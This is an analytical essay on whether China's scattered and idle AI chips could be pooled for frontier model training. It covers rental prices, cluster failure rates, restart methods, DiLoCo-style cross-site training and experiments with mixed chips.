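In November 2026, Washington announced a rule against renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. Outside China, B300 rents fell from $7.72 per chip-hour at the end of October to $7.19 as Asian data centres looked for American customers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Inside China, B300 rents rose by nearly 10% after the middle of November, one reseller told the South China Morning Post. Scattered clusters can't explain that rise, because the arrangement of chips in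 China hadn't changed. The rise fits a shortage of the best chips, for which idle 910Bs were evidently no substitute. The evidence is thin, though, because the Chinese figure comes from a single reseller and foreign rents had started to fall in October, before the rule.

### Who rents in this market

Most of these numbers are asking prices. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for H100s outside China was $3.53 per chip-hour, while a transaction index stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If Chinese asking prices exceeded actual rents by the same proportion, the actual rent of an H100 server in September would have been about 64,000 yuan. The gap is probably smaller, because SMM builds its indices for individual chips partly from transactions (SMM, 2026).

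The market is also small enough for a few servers to move a price. The lowest A100 rent in the Yangtze Delta rose by 8.6% on 9 October because customers had taken the cheapest servers. Some of the reported demand may not be real either. In July, two buyers were each looking for 128 H100 servers, but suppliers doubted that the requests were genuine, and SMM saw a large gap between reported and actual demand, according to its *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity*.

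The companies that do most frontier training own their chips or lease them privately, and SMM's composite index excludes customised, hosted and non-public capacity (SMM, 2026). The training customers who do appear in SMM's reports are small. One wanted 16 H200 servers, or 128 chips, to pre-train a model with 300 billion parameters. In April the brokerage Dongwu Securities said that only the top cloud companies could get relatively sufficient high-end computing power, while second-tier clouds and model developers were far short of it (Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026)). High rents are therefore much stronger evidence that smaller companies are short of chips than that Alibaba or ByteDance could fill a larger cluster.

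### Was the cheap rental of 2024 a surplus?

Low Chinese rents compared with American ones are weak evidence of idle chips, because a similar gap has appeared in both surplus and shortage. In September 2024, during the surplus, the Financial Times found that a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. In autumn 2026, during a shortage, an H100 cost $2.14 per chip-hour in China against an advertised $3.53 abroad, again a gap of about 40%. Chinese rents may be lower partly because they cover less, since SMM's standard terms leave out maintenance and software services.

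The fall in Chinese rents during 2024 is better evidence, and it shows that for a while China had more H100s than paying customers. H100 rents roughly halved in ten months, whereas a decline of 80% over five years would have cut them by less than a quarter in that time. Poor chips can't be the reason, because the H100 was among the best chips anyone could buy. 36Kr's sources said that demand for pre-training had waned and that many companies were waiting for Nvidia's next generation. TechSpot reported that some owners left their data centres switched off rather than run them at a loss.

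The surplus of 2024 came mostly from a lull in demand. If the H100s had been cheap mainly because they were in the wrong places, with poor networks and few staff, their rents should have stayed low after demand returned, at least in western China. But by September 2026, H100s there cost nearly as much to rent as those around Shanghai. Nobody seems to have published 2024 rents by lot size, which would be a more direct test.

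Poor quality is a better explanation for the Ascend 910B's low rent. Even in the shortage of 2026, it rented for half as much as an A100, and for even less in western China. The discount may not have been as large in 2024, but the chips and the software problem were the same. Low rent doesn't prove that the chips were idle, since a 910B in heavy use may still rent for little. But if pooling could still have put much capacity to better use in 2026, these prices suggest that most of it was in 910Bs.

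## What a very large training run needs from its cluster

Pooling China's spare chips would help frontier training only if one job could use them all. Most of the spare capacity is probably in Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, and about 300,000 of those would match 100,000 H100s. Huawei has trained a model efficiently on 8,192 Ascends, and ByteDance has done the same on 12,288 Nvidia chips. Much larger jobs lose more time to waiting and hardware failures. Meta found that its usual training method would waste more than half of a 100,000-GPU cluster's time.

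### One step of training

The best-documented large run is that of Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of one H100, and training also has to store intermediate results. Meta therefore split both the model and the training text, using three methods together:

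- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among the eight GPUs of a server. These GPUs swap partial results within every layer, so they need the fastest links.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each of 16 servers a different group of layers. Each server passes its results on to the next.
- Data parallelism repeats this 128-GPU arrangement 128 times. Every copy of the model works on different text.

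Multiplying 8, 16 and 128 gives the 16,384 GPUs. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues had shown how to combine the three methods, and reached 52% of peak speed on 3,072 GPUs.

Training repeats one cycle, called a step, over and over. Meta's schedule allowed for 1.2 million of them.

1. Each of the 128 copies gets 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, which makes about 16.8 million tokens in all.
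2. Each copy predicts every next token in its passages and measures how wrong it was.
3. Each copy works backwards through its layers to find the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how a small change would affect the error.
4. The copies exchange their gradients and combine them.
5. Every copy makes the same change to its parameters, and the next step begins.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work backwards from the error. A Llama 3 training step therefore needed about 6 × 405 billion parameters × 16.8 million tokens ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Meta's GPUs each did about 400 trillion useful operations per second, so together they finished a step in about six seconds.

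The usual measure of efficiency is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) defines as the observed training speed divided by the speed at peak arithmetic. With 8,192 GPUs, Meta got 430 trillion operations per second from each H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion, for an MFU of 43%. With 16,384 GPUs, MFU was 41%, or 38% when training on very long passages.

MFU measures utilization only while the cluster is training. We multiply it by the share of time the cluster spends training to get u, the share of peak arithmetic that a whole run turns into useful work.

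### Where the time goes

Pipelines leave some chips idle because the last server can't start until the first results reach it. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting each copy's text into small batches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p servers in the pipeline and n small batches, the share of time lost to idling is (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n).

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), from Huawei's Pangu Team, describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips, with 8 stages in each pipeline. For much of the run, 128 copies of the model shared 2,048 passages per step, so each copy had 16, and the idle share was 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%. Huawei cut this to 6.8% by giving each chip six smaller groups of layers instead of one large one. If it had doubled the chips without adding passages to each step, each copy would have had only 8 passages, and by the same formula the idle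 share would have risen to nearly 13%.

The network adds a delay at the end of each step. Each GPU training Llama 3 was responsible for about 3.2 billion parameters. It had to send about 13 gigabytes of gradients and 6 gigabytes of updated parameters, which takes at least 0.4 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second. That is a small part of a six-second step, and Meta could send much of the data while the GPUs were still calculating. Pangu Ultra's links between servers were half as fast.

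Memory limits training less than inference, but it matters more in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many specialised parts for each token. These models do less arithmetic per parameter but still have to store all the parameters and send tokens to the right chips. When a chip runs out of memory, it has to recalculate intermediate results or fetch them from the server's slower memory.

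Huawei's own results show the difference. Pangu Ultra, which uses all its parameters for every token, reached an MFU of 52%. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports only 30% for a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9% for an earlier setup with 4,000. Similar changes raised the MFU of a smaller model by about a third, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). *Pangu Ultra MoE* notes that Ascends have a lot of computing power relative to their memory and communication speed. Most of the strongest models are now mixtures of experts, so 30% is the better guide to what Ascends would achieve in a frontier run.

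These are all Huawei's own figures. At 52% of its peak, a 910B does about 175 trillion useful operations per second, less than half of what Meta got from an H100. The 52% is higher than Llama 3's 41%, but that doesn't show that Ascends outperform H100s, because a slower chip is easier to keep busy.

Slow machines hold up the rest of the cluster. Jiang and colleagues report that about 0.5% of ByteDance's machines were substantially slower than the others, and that some took about 10% longer to do the same calculation. Removing them raised the job's MFU by about 0.7%. ByteDance also saw MFU fall gradually over weeks, because small irregular pauses in the software made the chips start exchanging data at different times. It had to build its own monitoring tools to find the cause.

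The losses increase as a job uses more chips. With the amount of text per step fixed, ByteDance's MFU fell from 59.1% on 3,072 GPUs to 55.2% on 12,288. Four times as many chips still made training 3.7 times as fast.

### Failures at 100,000 chips

In ordinary large-scale training, one failed GPU stops the whole job. The cluster then reloads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and resumes from there. During 54 days of training, Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions, one every 3.1 hours, and hardware caused about 78% of them. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and the cluster still spent over 90% of its time training.

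If chips fail independently, a larger cluster fails proportionally more often. Llama 3's rate at 100,000 chips would be:

3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 30 minutes

Other clusters have very different failure rates. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with only 1,024 GPUs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites an Alibaba cluster in which 1.5% of servers failed each day. A job with 1,000 GPUs needs 125 servers, so at that rate the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1 − 0.985¹²⁵, or about 85%.

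The best evidence on very large jobs comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. The paper puts the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, and the time to restart at up to 10 minutes. Restarting takes longer as clusters grow. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

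| Failure rate taken from | Time between failures at 100,000 chips | Share of time training with 10-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1,024-GPU job | 5 minutes | almost none |
| Alibaba cluster | 8 minutes | almost none |
| Meta, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Meta, later job with about 32,000 GPUs | 50 minutes | 80% |

The range may be wide partly because the sources count different things. For example, some of Alibaba's failures may not have stopped a job. But Meta's own rates differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that hardware quality and maintenance also matter a great deal.

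Meta's solution is to let most of the cluster carry on after a failure. It divides the GPUs into large groups, each with a full copy of the model, and restarts only the group that contains the broken chip. In a test with 98,000 H100s, there were 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that each failure stops the whole cluster for 3 minutes and leaves it without one group for another 7. In an 18-minute cycle, that gives:

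(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The 80% figure is somewhat optimistic. In the test, training stopped for about 3 minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The 3-minute total appears to assume two repairs that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. With the delays Meta measured, the figure is about 71%.

Meta's GPUs each did about 450 trillion operations per second in this test, an MFU of about 45%. With 80% of the time spent training, u would be about 36%, compared with 20% under the old method. The better restart method therefore increases training output as much as adding 80% more chips would.

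Some failures can damage a model as well as delay its training. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six such interruptions in the Llama 3 run and Google's estimate of one every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta traced 37 interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values.

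Chinese companies have had plenty of practice with failures. On Alibaba Cloud, 43.4% of the most demanding jobs ended abnormally, according to *Unicron* (2024). ByteDance restarted one run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs over 100 times, and its software found and fixed over 90% of the faults automatically. A later ByteDance system kept 9,600 GPUs training for 97% of the time over three months, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports. (It also gives 38,236 failures for the same period. That would be one every three and a half minutes, with only six seconds lost to each, so the count almost certainly covers many other jobs.)

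A county data centre is unlikely to have comparable tools or engineers. If a developer such as ByteDance took over its chips, the chips could become more useful without hardware changes, provided the network was good enough.

### How long a frontier run would take

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 13 times as many as Llama 3 405B needed. On 100,000 H100s at an MFU of 40%, using 16-bit arithmetic, the time is:

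5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds ≈ 146 days

Other clusters would take much longer at the same MFU.

| Cluster | Training time |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 146 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 910Bs | about 430 days |
| 100,000 H20s | about 980 days |
| 10,000 H100s | about four years |

These times don't include time lost to failures. If the cluster of 100,000 H100s trained for only 80% of the time, the run would take about 183 days, and at 44% it would take about 330. The Ascend's time is uncertain because sources disagree about the 910B's peak speed. At the 30% MFU of Huawei's mixture-of-experts run, the Ascend cluster would take about 570 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work could nearly halve the times for the Nvidia chips.

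### What makes a 10,000-chip cluster real

Alibaba Cloud's An Lin says a true 10,000-chip cluster needs a fast network, efficient scheduling and stable operation despite frequent hardware failures, according to ChinaTalk.

The ordinary links between a fake cluster's data centres can't carry a large model's gradients quickly enough for the chips to work as one cluster. Researchers are trying to change this with experimental training methods that need less communication. The owner can't fix the problem by reorganising the work, and may have to move the chips.

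A pseudo cluster has a scheduling problem, because its owner has split it between separate jobs. This could be easy to fix if the network already connects all the chips, since the owner can stop the smaller jobs and start a large one. But if the builder saved money by giving each group of servers its own network, the cluster has the same problem as a fake one.

Splitting a cluster isn't necessarily wasteful either. Developers have to run many small experiments before a large run, and a company with several models may do better by training them at the same time. But on shared clusters, competition from background tasks and network faults can slow training by about 35% on average, according to a finding cited in *TrainMover*.

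An's definition of a true cluster requires all the chips to be in one data centre, which is stricter than a very large training run needs. Meta's 98,000 GPUs were in four nearby buildings connected by one high-speed network. Messages between buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Meta kept each copy of the model inside one building and sent only gradients between buildings.

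Stability is the hardest requirement to check from outside. A buyer can inspect the cables and the scheduling software, but only a long run shows whether the operator can find one bad server among a thousand. One technical expert told TMTPost that speculators had put chips into whatever data centre they could find without solving stability or fault tolerance. A cluster built this way could have 10,000 chips on one network and still be unable to finish a large run.

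### Can China just use more chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks China can get the compute it needs by combining more chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that he called AI "a parallel computing problem" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said energy in China is free and asked why the country couldn't combine four or ten times as many chips. Huang has a commercial interest in this view because it weakens the case for restricting sales of Nvidia's chips.

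ChinaTalk replies by comparing two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100e. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of Nvidia's newest and 600,000 H100s and H800s. Its best chips are in a few purpose-built data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, but 6.5 million are weak ones such as the H20, and its 50,000 best chips are scattered across several clusters. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana could train the next generation of frontier models, for three reasons.

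The first factor is numerical precision. Nvidia's newest chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, while older chips can't. Where 4-bit training works, this gives Nvidiana more computing power than the 8-bit count shows, so the two countries weren't equal to begin with.

The argument from memory speed is weaker. ChinaTalk expects much of Huaweiopolis's computing power to be useless for inference because the chips would be idle while data loads from memory. That may be true of Ascends, but an H20 reads 4 terabytes per second. If the 6.5 million weak chips were all H20s, together they could read 26 million terabytes per second. Nvidiana's chips could read only about 12 million, even if each matched the 8 terabytes per second of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A Huaweiopolis built from H20s would therefore probably be very good at inference.

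Network speed is the strongest of the three reasons. A job spread over more chips has to exchange more data, and each chip has less work to do between exchanges. ByteDance's results suggest that little efficiency is lost in going from 3,000 to 12,000 chips, so Huang's "4x" is reasonable at that scale. But Jiang and colleagues note that the amount of text processed in each training step can't grow indefinitely without harming the model. This limits how many copies of the model can work at once.

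Huawei's Pangu Ultra run shows where the limit on the number of useful chips would come. Each copy of the model used 64 chips, and each training step processed 2,048 passages of text. On 300,000 chips there would be nearly 4,700 copies, so more than half would be idle. To use them all, Huawei would have to process more text per step or divide the model among more chips, which requires more communication. Frontier models are much bigger than Pangu Ultra and can use more chips per copy, so the limit isn't fixed, but adding chips brings diminishing returns.

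Hardware failures also weaken Huang's argument, and ChinaTalk doesn't discuss them. If Ascends failed as often as the GPUs used to train Llama 3, a job using 300,000 of them would fail every 10 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, the job would make almost no progress. With Meta's newer method, it could train about two-thirds of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a job using 670,000 H20s, which also match 100,000 H100s on paper, would fail every four or five minutes and could train only about a third of the time, even with Meta's method.

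Slow links make synchronous training, the usual method for large models, take longer, but they don't change its results, because each step waits until all the gradients have arrived. If Llama 3's links had been 100 times slower, each exchange would have taken about 38 seconds and MFU would have fallen from 41% to about 6%, but the parameters after each step would have been the same. ChinaTalk therefore goes too far when it claims that gradients delayed by slow links can push a model in inconsistent directions and stop it from converging, meaning that its errors no longer shrink as training continues.

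The claim does apply to asynchronous methods, in which chips keep training on outdated gradients, and Jiang and colleagues warn that this may make the model worse. Missing gradients seem to do less harm. Meta repeatedly removed whole copies of the model from test runs on 256 GPUs and found no lasting loss of accuracy, although those models were tiny by frontier standards. Unreliable links can also crash a synchronous run. When connections at ByteDance dropped for a few seconds, the software timed out and the job stopped, so engineers had to raise the time limit.

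ChinaTalk's comparison of the two countries also can't separate the effect of poor chip quality from that of fragmentation, because Nvidiana's best chips are concentrated and Huaweiopolis's are scattered. A fairer test would put Huaweiopolis's 7 million chips in data centres as well built as Nvidiana's. Huaweiopolis would still have more failures and more communication between chips, but the gap between the countries would be smaller than ChinaTalk suggests.

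If large numbers of weak chips can train a frontier model, export rules that only limit the performance of each chip won't be enough to stop China from training one. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's. His later bill, the SCALE Act, drops that cap and instead limits the performance of each chip to 110% of the best that China can make at scale.

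### How far Huawei's networked systems help

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them with very fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, so every chip has a fast connection to every other. Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei's system has almost twice the 16-bit computing power, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

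CloudMatrix addresses part of the network problem by connecting 384 chips with fast links. For Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei had to limit traffic between servers because it was much slower than traffic inside a server of eight chips. On CloudMatrix, a developer can spread a large mixture-of-experts model over many more chips before reaching the slower network. But Huawei designed Pangu Ultra MoE around the 910B, so the model's 30% MFU doesn't measure how well CloudMatrix trains models.

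The system uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's, or 2.5 times as much per operation. Patel and colleagues don't consider this a serious limit in China, which has plenty of electricity, so Huang's claim about energy is better supported.

Reliability is a bigger concern. Each CloudMatrix system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia designed a similar system with 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production, because its many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 330 CloudMatrix systems, with about 127,000 chips and 2.3 million transceivers. A developer would also have to connect the 330 systems with a slower network, as in any other large cluster.

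Huawei has made about 650,000 910Cs, in theory enough for five such clusters. CloudMatrix therefore answers much of ChinaTalk's objection about networks, as long as Huawei can keep getting the memory to make more 910Cs. It doesn't help much with the idle 910Bs, which are in older servers.

Those 910Bs could still be useful if a developer pooled 150,000 of them, a quarter of all that Huawei has made, on one good network. At Llama 3's failure rate, the cluster would break down about every 20 minutes. At an MFU of 30%, training with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 15 months with Meta's newer restart method, or about two years with ordinary 10-minute restarts. Both are much shorter than the four years that 10,000 H100s would need, but the cluster would be 18 times as large as the one Huawei used to train Pangu Ultra.

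## Experiments in training across sites and mixed chips

A few large data centres with similar chips can train one model together if fast fibre connects them, as Google has done with its Gemini models. It's much less clear that hundreds of small sites with mixed chips could. Researchers have found ways to train over slow links, but their published comparisons with ordinary training stop at about 10 billion parameters. The best-documented Chinese trials used about 1,000 chips each. Training a frontier model on 150,000 idle Ascend 910Bs without moving them would involve a far larger model and far more chips than these experiments.

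### Two terabytes at every step

At each step of ordinary training, the copies of a trillion-parameter model have 2 terabytes of gradients to exchange, at two bytes per parameter. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, that takes:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ (400 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 40 seconds

Each Llama 3 training step took about six seconds. If two sites waited 40 seconds after each step of that length, their chips would be busy 13% of the time.

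An owner with more money can buy a faster link. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second. The exchange takes 0.3 seconds at that speed. Distance adds little time, because a signal covers 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

Epoch worked through a much larger case, in which 23 American sites on a 4,800 km network train a 72-trillion-parameter model. Each exchange between sites takes about 220 milliseconds, while the calculation in each step takes nearly five seconds. The network costs $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

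However, these sites would be enormous and purpose-built. The smallest would have about 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, while some Chinese centres have a few hundred chips of any kind. China's scattered chips also don't meet any of the three conditions that ordinary large-scale training assumes. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists these as a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

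### Exchanging less often

The alternative to a faster link is to use it less. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, between 24 and 500 in Google's papers.
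3. It subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference, which takes the place of a gradient.
4. The sites average their differences. A second update rule moves the shared model accordingly, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model and starts again.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups of chips could train a model as well as ordinary training did, with 500 times less communication. If the groups complete 500 six-second steps between exchanges, the 40-second wait wastes only 1.3% of the time.

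Unlike slow synchronous training, DiLoCo changes the result, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 30 steps between exchanges. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with ordinary training, so a positive number is worse.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
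|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for frontier training, but it rises with the number of copies. Error falls slowly as developers add computation, so even a 1% increase in error is a meaningful loss. Using these results, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight is like cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. This estimate slightly overstates the penalty, because DiLoCo with a single copy does better than ordinary training.

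Charles and colleagues calculated how long training would take over slower networks, but did not measure it on real ones. They also trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, which did better than models trained the ordinary way, as their formulas had predicted.

DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, which needs a fast link for a short time. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) send one part at a time, continue training while it travels, and compress each number to four bits. In their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, the chips stayed busy 95% of the time with a link of at most 5 gigabits per second, compared with 300 for ordinary training. Outside the simulation, they trained models of at most 4 billion parameters, using two copies of each.

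At four bits per parameter, sites training a trillion-parameter model must send half a terabyte. If they spread the transfer over 24 six-second steps, they need about 28 gigabits per second, and a single 400-gigabit link has 14 times that capacity. In theory, these methods remove most of the bandwidth problem, even for a very large model.

### Sites that fail or fall behind

In DiLoCo, sites still wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that wait. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, allows a short grace period for the others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails rejoins later with a fresh copy of the model.

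Training in separate groups of chips could help China with chip failures as well as its network problem. In a simulation, Google assumed 150,000 chips that each fail once a year, nearly six times as often as those used for Llama 3. Ordinary training spent 72% of its time on useful work, or 88% if it could drop broken chips and continue. Training in eight separate groups raised this to 98%. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way scored about as well as those trained the ordinary way.

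Google also tested the method on two generations of its own chips, with a 2-billion-parameter model. Making fast groups wait for slow ones wasted 16% of the time. Removing the wait eliminated that loss but made the model worse, and the grace period restored most of the quality. The two generations shared a maker and software, so they were much easier to combine than Nvidia and Huawei chips.

In another experiment, Google simulated using chips that are idle only at night by adding up to three times the original computing power for parts of a training run. The run finished in 62% of the original time with no clear loss of quality, compared with 80% for ordinary training. Some of China's off-peak computing time may therefore be usable for training, although this model too had only 2 billion parameters.

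*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a company announcement, reports the largest real test. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would over the same links. This is a useful demonstration of speed, but nobody would choose conventional methods for links that slow.

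*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper by independent researchers at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the original method's exchanges as bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by slow or failing sites. Its remedy, which lets copies of the model agree only approximately, improved chip use on models of up to about a billion parameters. The paper was peer reviewed, but Google's account of the 12-billion-parameter run has not been independently confirmed.

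### What others have trained across sites

Companies that train over the public internet have gone further in combining hardware from separate owners, though not in scale. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 by having contributors' machines work separately for about 38 minutes and then exchange updates for 7 minutes, so the exchanges took about 16% of the time. According to Epoch AI, the model was about as capable as a small Chinese model from the same period trained with similar computation, so the method did not severely reduce its capability.

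In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest models. The most powerful active network it found, Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at a speed equivalent to about 2,300 H100s running at 40% MFU. Epoch thinks that much larger runs are technically feasible but that these projects won't gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. China's government or a large Chinese company might gather chips more easily, so Epoch's view on technical feasibility is more relevant to China than its forecast about chips.

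American laboratories have concentrated on joining large sites:

- Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centres, SemiAnalysis reported in 2024. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that the number of sites and the distances are unknown.
- For Gemini 2.5, Google split each step's text between several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI.
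- Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.
- Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer.

These companies were adding sites because a single site could not easily get enough power, not to make use of stranded chips. Epoch still expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get one, since long-distance links add points of failure and make scheduling and recovery harder.

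### Trials between Chinese cities

In September 2024, the analyst Patrick Moorhead wrote on X that China was the first to train one generative AI model across multiple data centres, but his claim is unverified. Windows Central's *China is "the first to train a single generative AI model across multiple data centers"* reports that he heard it from "a very large company" in a conversation covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Moorhead named no model, developer or site. If SemiAnalysis is right that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, announced in December 2023, across multiple data centres, China was probably not first.

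China Telecom says it trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over 120 km of installed fibre, at more than 95% of single-site speed (Developing Telecoms, *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*). It later announced a pilot over 500 km with the same number of GPUs and a 177-billion-parameter model (Developing Telecoms, *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*). Both are the operator's own claims.

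The 95% efficiency is believable, but it would not carry over to a much larger cluster. Suppose the missing 5% is time spent waiting for the link. With ten times as many chips and the same amount of text per step, the calculation takes a tenth of the time, but exchanging data over the link takes as long as before. Efficiency then falls to about 66%, and with 100 times as many chips it falls to 16%. A developer could make up for this with more fibre or more text per step, but 1,024 GPUs are too few to test whether that works.

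*AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025), a white paper from the Chinese network research institute Purple Mountain Laboratories, reports that all three national telecom operators have run cross-site training trials, over distances from tens of kilometres to about a thousand. Shanghai AI Laboratory, with China Telecom and China Unicom, announced a training run on mixed chips across 1,500 km. The institute complains that the industry has disclosed very little about the many trials it has announced. It also says that engineers configured nearly all of these trials by hand and that none linked data centres with different owners.

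Purple Mountain's design puts different layers of the model in different cities. The chips in each city send intermediate results to the next city and keep calculating while the data travels. The institute estimates that this design needs tens of gigabits per second, compared with hundreds for exchanging gradients in a cluster of a thousand chips.

### One model on several makes of chip

Even in one building, chips from different makers don't readily work together. Each maker has its own software and way of sending data between chips. The same matrix multiplication can also give slightly different answers on different chips, because they add numbers in a different order. Dividing the work equally would leave the faster chips idle while the slower ones finish.

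In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory describe training a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four kinds, which they identify only by letters. Their software gives every chip the same programming interface and lets chips of different makes write directly to each other's memory. It then searches for a good way to divide the model's layers among the chips.

The mixed cluster performed up to 16% better than a baseline that used a single kind of chip. Mixing chips can help because a good division of layers gives each chip work that suits it. One of the chips had 96 gigabytes of memory but could do only 182 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while another had 32 gigabytes but could do 512 trillion.

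To check accuracy, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each kind of chip and compared its prediction error with that on an Nvidia A100. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, within their 1.5% limit. But Meta's schedule for Llama 3 allowed 1.2 million steps, and small numerical differences may matter more over a longer run.

These are measurements in a preprint, so they are better evidence than an operator's announcement. They make it plausible that a skilled team can use an owner's mixed chips together. *H2* doesn't test the method between cities, where slow links would make balancing the chips harder.

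### Which scattered chips could be recovered

Epoch's estimate of the quality penalty implies that each eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the computation needed by about 1.5. This allows a rough calculation for 150,000 Ascend 910Bs, which on paper have the computing power of 51,000 H100s.

| Number of sites | Chips per site | Computation needed | Worth in one cluster, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
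| 1 | 150,000 | 1× | 51,000 |
| 8 | 18,750 | 1.5× | 34,000 |
| 64 | about 2,300 | 2.25× | 23,000 |
| 512 | about 290 | 3.4× | 15,000 |

The last two rows are guesses, since the measurements behind Epoch's estimate stop at eight copies. They could be too pessimistic, because the penalty shrinks as models grow. But they include only the penalty, and for small sites the other problems are probably worse.

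Memory is one constraint. With DiLoCo, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size, as *FoMoE* (2026) points out. At the precision Douillard and colleagues assume, a trillion parameters and the running averages that training keeps for each take up 12 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 125 H20s before any computation begins. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to share one copy among several sites that each have too little memory for the whole model, but reports tests only on models of at most a billion parameters.

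Separate ownership is another problem, and better algorithms can't solve it. Hundreds of centres would have to reserve their chips for the same months, run compatible software and agree on who pays when one of them delays the job.

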